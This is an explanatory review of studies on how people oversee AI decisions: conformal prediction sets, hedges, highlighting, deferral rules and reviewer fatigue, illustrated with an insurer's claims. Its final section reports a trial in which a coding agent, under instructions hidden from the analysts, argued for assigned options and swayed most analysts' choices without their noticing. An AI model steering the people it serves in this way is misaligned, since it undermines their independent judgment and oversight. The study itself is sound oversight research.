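Cresswell and colleagues' trial of conformal lists gives stronger evidence that showing uncertainty can improve decisions. They preregistered their main comparisons and recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, labelling the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a fixed list of the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list, which gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases.

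People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, so the advantage must come from the conformal lists being shorter, from their length telling people how sure the model was, or from both. The trial cannot show which. In a follow-up, the researchers made the conformal lists for emotions slightly longer, with 2.77 answers on average instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal lists made people clearly faster on the Wikipedia task but not on the other two.

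The trial has an important gap for the insurer, because no group saw only the model's single best answer, which is what the insurer's handlers see now. The model's first choice was right on 67.2% of the emotion labels, more often than people were with either list, so they would have done better to copy it. People with lists were also less accurate than the model on the Wikipedia task, but more accurate on photographs. Participants also learned the right answer after every response, and few reviewers at work get feedback that quickly.

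Participants seemed to rely on the conformal lists about as much as they should. On the emotion task, the screen showed the lists' coverage as about 92%, and people chose an answer from the list 92% of the time. But both figures are averages, so a handler could depart from the list on 8% of claims and do so on claims where the list contained the right answer.

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it is unclear how best to use a prediction set. In the earlier example, the model gave a claim a 5% chance of fraud, and the prediction set contained only full and partial payment. Suppose that an investigation costs €200 and that paying a fraudulent claim costs €10,000. If the probabilities are calibrated, skipping the investigation has an expected cost of €500 (5% of €10,000), so the handler should investigate. A handler who sees only the set can't tell whether the model gave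 fraud a 5% or a 0.05% chance, or which of the two payments is more likely.

People for whom errors have different consequences can each use a calibrated probability to decide what to do, but they can't do this with a prediction set. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets are optimal for someone who wants to make the worst case as good as possible. That goal might suit a doctor ruling out a fatal disease, but an insurer settling thousands of claims mostly cares about the average cost.

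However, the calculation above goes wrong if the 5% is uncalibrated, while a set keeps its average coverage even when the model's probabilities are poor. A screen could show both the set and the probabilities, but Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left out the probabilities and the order of the model's answers, so we can't tell from their trial how people would use the two together.

Most of these experiments score decisions by whether they turned out to be right, which Hullman and colleagues also object to. A handler who investigates the claim with a 5% chance of fraud will usually find none, and the decision will then be scored as a mistake even though it was right given the information available.

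### When people and the model fail on the same cases

Even a perfectly accurate uncertainty signal is of limited use if it directs reviewers to cases they can't judge either. Poelitz and colleagues attribute the result of the 2020 experiment to this problem, since participants also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. Cresswell and colleagues saw the same pattern in people working without help, who were least accurate on the items for which the model produced long lists. Conformal lists improved decisions most when they contained a single answer, so the main benefit came on cases that were easy for the model.

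In the insurer's audit, for example, the AI stated 80% confidence on 1,500 claims and got 1,120 of them (74.7%) right. Suppose the insurer tells handlers to decide all these claims themselves, and compare two teams that are each right on 90% of claims overall.

The first team is equally accurate on all claims. It gets 1,350 of the 1,500 flagged claims right, 230 more than the AI. The second team has trouble with the same claims as the AI, and is right on only 70% of the flagged claims, compared with 93.5% of the others. It gets 1,050 of the flagged claims right, 70 fewer than the AI. Both teams received the same signal and followed it. Handlers improve on the AI only if they are right on more than 74.7% of the flagged claims, and you can't tell whether they are from their overall accuracy.

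The insurer can find out by having handlers decide a sample of low-confidence claims without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they do no better than the AI, a more visible warning won't help. The handlers need information the AI lacked, such as a photograph of the damage, a call to the customer or advice from a colleague who knows the building rules. Hullman and colleagues point out that uncertainty can prompt people to gather more evidence, and this benefit does not depend on the reviewer already being more accurate than the model.

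### Hedged wording

A language model can also express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". Models seldom do this unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which they tended to give decisive answers rather than express uncertainty. A study cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that when models do hedge, the wording often fails to match their internal confidence.

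Poelitz and colleagues tested how hedges affect the people who read them. They showed 210 people recordings of exchanges from the same piece-picking puzzle, in which the person normally can't see which piece the AI has placed. After a move, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

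| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
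| Original message and a view of the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The AI often just repeated their own vague words. With well-placed hedges, they could tell the moves apart about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers placed those hedges using the answer key, which no working system has.

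The version that a real system could produce did much worse. It added a hedge whenever the AI's stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough, which hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Participants accepted the hedged right moves 49% of the time, down from 87% with the description alone. They accepted the wrong moves without a hedge 62% of the time, up from 56%, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. Both changes come from small numbers of moves and could be due to chance.

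Participants rated how confident the AI sounded out of 100. They gave it 85.7 with the description alone, 58.5 with well-placed hedges and 56.6 with badly placed ones. A company that tested its hedges only by asking users whether the AI sounded less confident would count both designs as successes.

Much of the increase in questioning wrong moves came from the description, even though it expresses no uncertainty. It tells people which piece the AI chose, so they can compare it with the one they meant. It also led people to question almost no additional right moves. If the insurer's handlers responded in the same way, descriptions would lead them to question 170 more wrong recommendations and only 37 more right ones. Adding perfectly placed hedges would lead them to question another 166 wrong ones, but also another 451 right ones. The puzzle is very different from insurance work, and with about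 42 people per version, the small effects on right moves are imprecise. Still, "refuse under the gradual damage exclusion, because the pipe dripped for nine days" gives a handler something to check, unlike "refuse (probably)".

Evidence on hedges in ordinary question answering is harder to interpret because later papers give different accounts of a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers, and that an impersonal phrase worked less well. Poelitz and colleagues report that hedging reduced acceptance without making people more accurate. If the second account is right, those hedges lowered trust in correct answers as well as wrong ones.

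### Highlighted passages

In a long letter or a program, highlighting shows the reviewer where to look, which a single score for the whole output doesn't do. But the designer has to decide what the colour means.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight in AI-written code. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of code written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on the tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. To predict the edits, the researchers had earlier asked nine other programmers to fix the same kinds of output and recorded what share of them changed each token. The two methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

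| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Predicted edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per task (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on predicted edits than with highlights based on generation probabilities. The difference in tests passed looks large but was not statistically significant. Highlights based on generation probabilities did no better than no highlights on any of the researchers' measures.

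For example, in one task the code was meant to convert a number to base 7, and its only visible fault was an extra "0" at the end of every result. The predicted edits highlighted only that zero, while the generation probabilities highlighted ordinary words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were correct. A model gives a low probability to any word that could reasonably have been different, such as the name of a new variable.

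But the predicted edits had an unfair advantage because they came from people who had already fixed those exact pieces of code. They were close to an answer key, as were the well-placed hedges in the puzzle study. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could train a general edit-prediction model on records of what its programmers change. The insurer could try the same with the sentences that handlers rewrite in its letters. A model trained this way would still miss errors that handlers usually overlook. Even in the base 7 task, the code passed every test once the highlighted zero was deleted, but it still had a fault in a case that the tests did not cover.

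More recently, Villavicencio and colleagues compared highlighted words with coarser displays. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the answers were correct. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded by the model's probability of generating them.

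| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays was useful by the definition above. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. With one score, the difference in agreement between right and wrong answers was smaller than with no display, but the study found no significant change in this difference or in accuracy for any display. The uncertainty scores themselves may be part of the reason, since the researchers used them without adjusting them and describe such scores as often overconfident.

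The diagram of reasoning steps had the side effect of making people check less. Those who saw it clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Checking less did little harm in this experiment, because people who checked more were no more accurate. In claims handling, where the linked document is often the policy itself, a display that discourages people from opening it could do real damage.

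### Choices an agent made without asking

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites or writing and running code, and makes choices along the way that nobody specified. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium visit for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent finds a price, and the teacher checks it against the website and buys the tickets. At the door, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed every child lived in the state.

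A confidence score might not have helped the teacher. The price was correct for residents, so an agent could rightly have given it a high score. The teacher needed to know that the agent had made an assumption about residence and that the price depended on it. A display of such assumptions also needs a different test from the displays above, because the output is often not simply right or wrong.

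In an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 48 people who knew some statistics read an AI agent's analyses of questions such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Analysts can reasonably choose different control variables and models to answer that question, and the results range from a positive effect to a negative one. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and, for another, three or nine side by side with a grid showing the choices behind each. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

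The researchers measured reliance by *weight of advice*, the change in a person's belief divided by the distance between the original belief and the advice. If someone first guesses 10, sees advice of 50 and ends at 40, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. When people saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41), a large effect (−0.63 on a standardised scale). Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of all the reasonable analyses.

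People rarely thought of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or model. This is evidence against relying on reviewers to spot questionable choices from a log of an agent's actions alone.

The comparison somewhat favours the display, because the single analysis was always the most extreme one available and an agent's usual output would be less misleading. The paths also came from human experts, so the experiment does not show that an agent can list its own alternatives well. The researchers removed outliers from the reliance measure, which they had not planned to do.

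People took 138 seconds longer on average when they saw several analyses, and they rated the task 0.67 points harder on a nine-point scale. Nine analyses seemed to reduce reliance on extreme results slightly more than three did, but took even longer, and the experiment was too small to confirm either difference. Three analyses are a reasonable starting point.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, built Sidecar to make use of the time people lose while an agent works. Sidecar, described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, is a side panel that follows the agent during its work. It lists decisions that the user's prompt left open, such as the formula a potluck planner uses to work out how many dishes to prepare, and links each one to the evidence. It also suggests directions the user might explore. Sixteen employees of a large technology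 company made short videos or small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without.

Participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of rose from 4 to 6. Six of them discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, early enough to step in. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. The researchers did not measure whether the finished videos and applications were any better, and five participants said that novelty was part of the appeal.

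Participants' comments suggest where the extra effort went. A designer with no coding background wanted to know where the spacing and font came from, but she got cards about an algorithm she had been happy to leave to the agent. Another participant found that each suggestion set off a new round of thinking ahead before they had dealt with the last one. Both complaints are about which choices appear and how fast, which the tool's designer can change while keeping the list.

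An agent that settles claims from start to finish would make many such choices. For a stolen bicycle, it might use the purchase price or the replacement price, and count the child seat as part of the bicycle or as a separate item. If handlers spent an extra 138 seconds per claim looking at alternatives, all 10,000 claims would take an extra 383 hours a month, nearly half the time needed to read every file from scratch. The insurer could reduce that by listing only the choices that would change the payout.

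## Choosing which cases a person reviews

The third condition is that a person sees the cases that need one. *Deferral* means the AI passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The simplest rule is to have a handler review every claim. Under *selective prediction*, the AI decides the claims it is sure of and defers the rest. Under *learning to defer*, the AI defers the claims that the particular handler is likely to decide better than it would.

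These rules are meant to get decisions right. *Active learning* also selects cases for people to label, but *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as training the best model with the fewest labels. If a hailstorm produces 200 nearly identical claims that the AI gets wrong, a few labels may be enough to teach the model, but all 200 customers still need the right decision.

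### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a right answer costs *w_c*, a wrong one *w_e* and declining *w_r*. If the chance of error is *p*, answering costs *p* × *w_e* + (1 − *p*) × *w_c* on average. The classifier should decline when this is more than *w_r*, which happens when

*p* > (*w_r* − *w_c*) / (*w_e* − *w_c*)

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives Chow's threshold as a ratio of costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs an insurer €200, a right one costs nothing and a review costs €10. The threshold is then 10 / 200, or a 5% chance of error, so the AI should decide a claim alone only if it is at least 95% likely to be right.

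That would be correct if every review ended in the right decision, but the insurer's handlers catch only 60% of errors. Reviewing a claim therefore saves *p* × 0.60 × €200 on average, which exceeds €10 only when *p* is above about 8.3%. The table applies this to the three confidence groups from the audit. Its last column also counts false overrides, at the 5% rate assumed earlier.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong | Error rate | Gain from review | Gain with false overrides |
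| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1,500 | 380 | 25.3% | €30,600 | €19,400 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 300 | 12.0% | €11,000 | −€11,000 |
| 99% | 6,000 | 120 | 2.0% | −€45,600 | −€104,400 |

Not counting false overrides, the insurer gains €30,600 a month by reviewing only the least certain group and €41,600 by reviewing the two least certain groups. It loses €4,000 by reviewing everything, because the AI's overall error rate of 8% is just below the threshold.

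If each false override also costs €200, the average gain from a review is 200 × (0.60*p* − 0.05 × (1 − *p*)) − 10, and the threshold rises to 20 / 130, or 15.4%. Only the least certain group is then worth reviewing, and reviewing everything loses €96,000. Reviewing the middle group breaks even at a false override rate of 2.5%, so the insurer needs to know that rate quite precisely before deciding whether to review that quarter of its claims.

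### Learning to defer

Chow's rule puts a fixed cost on declining, so it sends the same claims to a person however good that person is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed cost with the loss from the expert's own decision. The system tries to minimise

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + ℓ_exp(*x*, *y*, *m*) × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

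Here *x* is the case, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the expert's. The rule *r*(*x*) equals 1 when the system defers, and the terms in braces select whichever loss applies. If all mistakes cost the same and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

The system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right on this case as the model's best answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee for each expert and sends the case wherever the expected total cost is lowest.

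The two teams from the previous section show how Chow's rule and learning to defer differ. Each team decided the 1,500 least certain claims without the AI. The first got 90% right and the second 70%. Leaving one of these claims to the AI costs an average of €51 in errors. Passing it to the first team costs €30 (€20 in errors plus a €10 fee), and passing it to the second costs €70. Chow's rule with a fixed €10 cost would send the claims to either team, but learning to defer would send them only to the first.

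Mozannar and Sontag also train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialise. In their illustration, a simple model can't fit two groups of cases at once, and the expert makes no mistakes on the larger group. A model trained alone would probably fit neither group, while one trained with the expert passes the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one. If the expert leaves the company, though, the model may do poorly on the cases it used to pass on. The insurer would also need enough past decisions from each handler to estimate where that handler does well.

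### When there are too few reviewers

If we ignore false overrides, the 8.3% threshold sends 4,000 claims a month to handlers. If they have time for only 2,000, the insurer has to rank the claims and start at the top. Reviewing the 1,500 least certain claims and 500 from the middle group gains €32,800. The first 1,500 reviews gain €20.40 each and the next 500 only €4.40. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* describes the same pattern in Chow's trade-off between errors and rejections, where the first rejections reduce errors the most.

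*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that looks for animals in wildlife camera photographs and defers some of them to people. To account for limited staff, the researchers capped the share of images people would see, then chose the range of model scores to defer that gave the highest accuracy within that cap. At a 1% deferral rate, people would check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which the researchers estimated would take at most 3 hours instead of 302.

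The insurer should rank claims by expected savings per minute, not by confidence alone. A claim with a 25% chance of error that takes 20 minutes to check saves €1.50 a minute before staff costs. One with a 12% chance that takes five minutes saves nearly twice as much per minute. The ranking also needs a cut-off, because where the error rate is below 7.7%, handlers would spoil more decisions than they fixed, even if their time cost nothing. Without a cut-off, they might work their way down to claims with 99% confidence in a quiet month.

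### Confident errors and high stakes

If handlers see only the two less certain groups, they never see the 120 errors that the AI made with 99% confidence. On the insurer's figures, this is the right choice if all 6,000 claims in the 99% group are equally likely to be wrong, because reviewing them all would catch 72 errors at a cost of €833 for each €200 error. But if 60 of the 120 errors are in a batch of 300 travel claims, that batch has an error rate of 20%, and reviewing it gains €1,800 even after false overrides.

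Chow's rule depends on good estimates of the chance of error. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when those estimates are far off, and proposing separate thresholds for different classes. The insurer could set a threshold for each type of claim. To find a bad batch, it also needs to send some claims to a person regardless of confidence, such as a random sample or those on which a second model disagrees.

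When harms are rare but severe, the rule for choosing cases to review should depend on what a mistake would cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case, and the insurer can vary the cost of an error in the same way. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, a claim with a 2% chance of error is worth reviewing for €10 when a wrong decision would cost more than €833.

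When reviewers sometimes override correct recommendations, higher stakes alone don't justify a review. On claims with 99% confidence, the insurer's handlers would correct 1.2% of decisions and make 4.9% wrong, so if both kinds of mistake become more expensive, the review does more harm. Review can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. If wrongly reversing a refusal costs €200, reviewing a refusal is worthwhile once a wrongful refusal would cost more than €1,650. Refusing a valid claim after a house fire could easily cost that much, so a person should check those refusals whatever the AI's confidence. The insurer could also use a better reviewer. A senior handler who charges €30, catches 90% of errors and overrides 1% of correct recommendations is worth the fee once either mistake would cost more than about €3,660.

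In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, a person still read every mammogram. Software sent those with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. About 90% had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the comparison group, every mammogram had the usual two readers.

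The trial randomised 105,915 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, with no significant increase in false positives. Reading workload fell by 44.2%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this difference was not significant. The radiologists also saw the software's findings, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing up the reading. It does show that varying how much review each case gets can save a lot of work without leaving any case unread.

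### Deferral tested with people

Researchers usually test deferral by simulation. They collect answers from people and a model separately, then calculate how accurate the two would have been together under a given deferral rule. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues point out that this method assumes people treat a deferred case as if no AI were involved.

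*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used real raters but calculated its first result by combining their votes with an AI's answers. The AI fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and got 87.7% right. A majority vote of online raters, who had no help from the AI, got 80.6% right. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' vote on those sentences and the AI's answer on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

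The researchers chose the cut-off that did best on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which slightly overstates the improvement. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, however. The improvement took many ratings, roughly 50 for each additional right answer, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when other raters could see the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict. Practice may explain some of the increase, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted individual raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority vote with the AI's answers in the same way gave 90.3%, and showing raters the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference. An insurer would therefore have to recheck its deferral rule as its handlers improved.

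Bondi and colleagues tested what to tell people about a deferred case. They showed 198 people 80 wildlife photographs that their system had deferred, half of which the model had classified wrongly. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Seeing the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average. With no message, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5%, about chance, of the model's errors that deferral had sent them.

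Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would withhold it.

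| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. A claims handler could likewise assume there was no fraud if the AI recommended a payout but deferred on whether the claim was fraudulent.

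The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. No real system could select errors that well, so the result probably overstates accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with the tools might solve much of the problem, but the experienced clinicians also differed from the others in age and training.

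### What a queue of hard cases does to reviewers

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. This gives handlers more reason to stay alert, because one recommendation in six is wrong in the two less certain groups, compared with one in 12 or 13 overall. But the rule can also fill the queue with one kind of case. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung appeared in about 3% of the training images. When set to defer about 10% of all images, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of those that showed a collapsed lung.

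Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Accuracy was 75% when the two kinds were equally common, but 65% or 66% when one kind made up 90% of the queue. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They correctly identified 62% of smooth galaxies when most were smooth, 72% in the balanced queue and 79% when few were smooth.

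The opposite happens in airport screening experiments, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the uneven queues, switching answers was more often a mistake after a longer streak, though this analysis was exploratory. If most of the insurer's deferred claims deserved payment, a handler might refuse a good one because a refusal seemed overdue. The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the queue may be uneven, but they did not test such a warning.

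Accuracy did not fall over the 150 galaxies, so the study found no sign of fatigue. Radiologists may do worse as the morning goes on. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In Mou and colleagues' deferral rule, the expert's chance of being right can vary over time. Their system estimates that chance from whether the expert's recent decisions were right, so someone must later verify those decisions.

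*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks how many cases a reviewer has handled. Once fatigue sets in, each case deferred to the reviewer makes their later decisions less reliable, so the system must balance deferring a case now against saving the reviewer's effort for a harder one. It also keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit.

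Both methods beat ordinary learning to defer in tests that used only simulated reviewers. Mou and colleagues based some of their simulated reviewers on the accuracy of real image annotators, including nine whose accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points during a session. Zhang and colleagues assumed how accuracy would change with fatigue. In one of their tests, reviewers peak at 80% to 100% accuracy and then decline towards 40% to 50% as they work through a sequence of up to 200 images. A method that allows for fatigue should perform better under those conditions. The insurer can find out whether its handlers tire this way by comparing their accuracy on similar claims early and late in a shift. If they do, a break or a shorter shift may be simpler than a new deferral rule.

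## Forming a judgment independent of the AI

The fourth condition is that reviewers can form their own view. Sending the right claims to handlers helps only if they can spot the AI's mistakes, and seeing its recommendation can make that harder.

*Independence* is the degree to which a reviewer's answer would have been the same if the AI's answer had been different. Suppose a claims handler can pay or refuse a claim. Her decision is independent if she would refuse it whatever the AI recommended. If she would follow either recommendation, then the recommendation determined the outcome, however carefully she read the file.

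Nobody can observe both versions of the same decision, but an experimenter can choose the AI's recommendation at random and compare the two groups of reviewers. With two options, A and B,

dependence = P(reviewer chooses A | AI favours A) − P(reviewer chooses A | AI favours B)

and independence is 1 minus dependence. If reviewers choose A 86% of the time when the AI favours it and 14% of the time when the AI favours B, the AI's preference decided 72% of the answers, and independence is 28%. This assumes that nobody chooses an option because the AI opposed it. Contrarians would cancel out some of the followers, so true independence would be lower.

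The catch rate alone doesn't show how independent a reviewer's judgment is. Suppose two claims handlers each override 60% of the AI's wrong recommendations. Without the AI, the first would also have decided 60% of those claims correctly, but the second would have decided 90% correctly. The first handler needs training or better information, while the second already knows enough and would do better if she saw the recommendation later or not at all.

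A reviewer's final answer should sometimes depend on the AI, or she would gain nothing from it. If the AI points out a clause that the handler missed, she should change her mind. The AI's answer does harm when it leads her to drop a correct view or keeps her from forming one. One cause is *anchoring*, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. People tend to adjust the first figure or proposal they see instead of starting afresh. A handler who would have valued a damaged floor at €700 might see the AI's €900, look for reasons why it is fair, and settle on €850.

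### Anthropic's trial with randomly assigned advice

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial that measured independence in almost exactly this way. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with the coding agent Claude Code. The data was about a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The cooperative's board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity.

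To reach a recommendation, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, gives the results for each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Chose the option the agent favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
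| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the strongest honest case for that option, but it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

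Across the four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Dependence, as defined above, was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The 86% consists of the 72% of decisions that the agent's preference determined, plus 14 points from the other 28%, where the analyst and the coin agreed half the time.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed extension. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By then, an analyst's estimate was usually above or below the board's threshold, which left less to argue about. But the four earlier choices had shaped that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations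 to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Having a view beforehand gave analysts limited protection against being swayed by the agent. In the 38 instances where an analyst stated a preference first, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, on 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

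The researchers then asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the other. 77% of analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The researchers had asked for reasons, not where the reasons came from, and anyone who finds an argument convincing is likely to repeat it. The answers are therefore weaker evidence than some commentators thought that the agent had planted ideas without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it.

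KIberblick describes other limits of the trial. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might argue less firmly. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, in a field new to the analysts, nearly a third of whom had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Ordinary agents still favor some options. When the agent had no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed different analysts in different directions, but an agent in ordinary use would push most of them the same way.

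Taking the agent away would restore analysts' independence, but it might also lead to many more serious flaws. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Graders who did not know which analyses had used AI found serious flaws in six of these 11 (55%) and in three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. According to 凤凰网, the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. Because the group was so small, the true rate of serious flaws without AI could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%, though even 23% is much higher than 6%.

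### Expertise, effort and a sense of ownership

Hiring experts may not be enough to secure judgment independent of the AI. In the Anthropic trial, 90% of the analysts rated themselves proficient or expert, and all had passed a test of causal inference. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to a second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). With only 50 people, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

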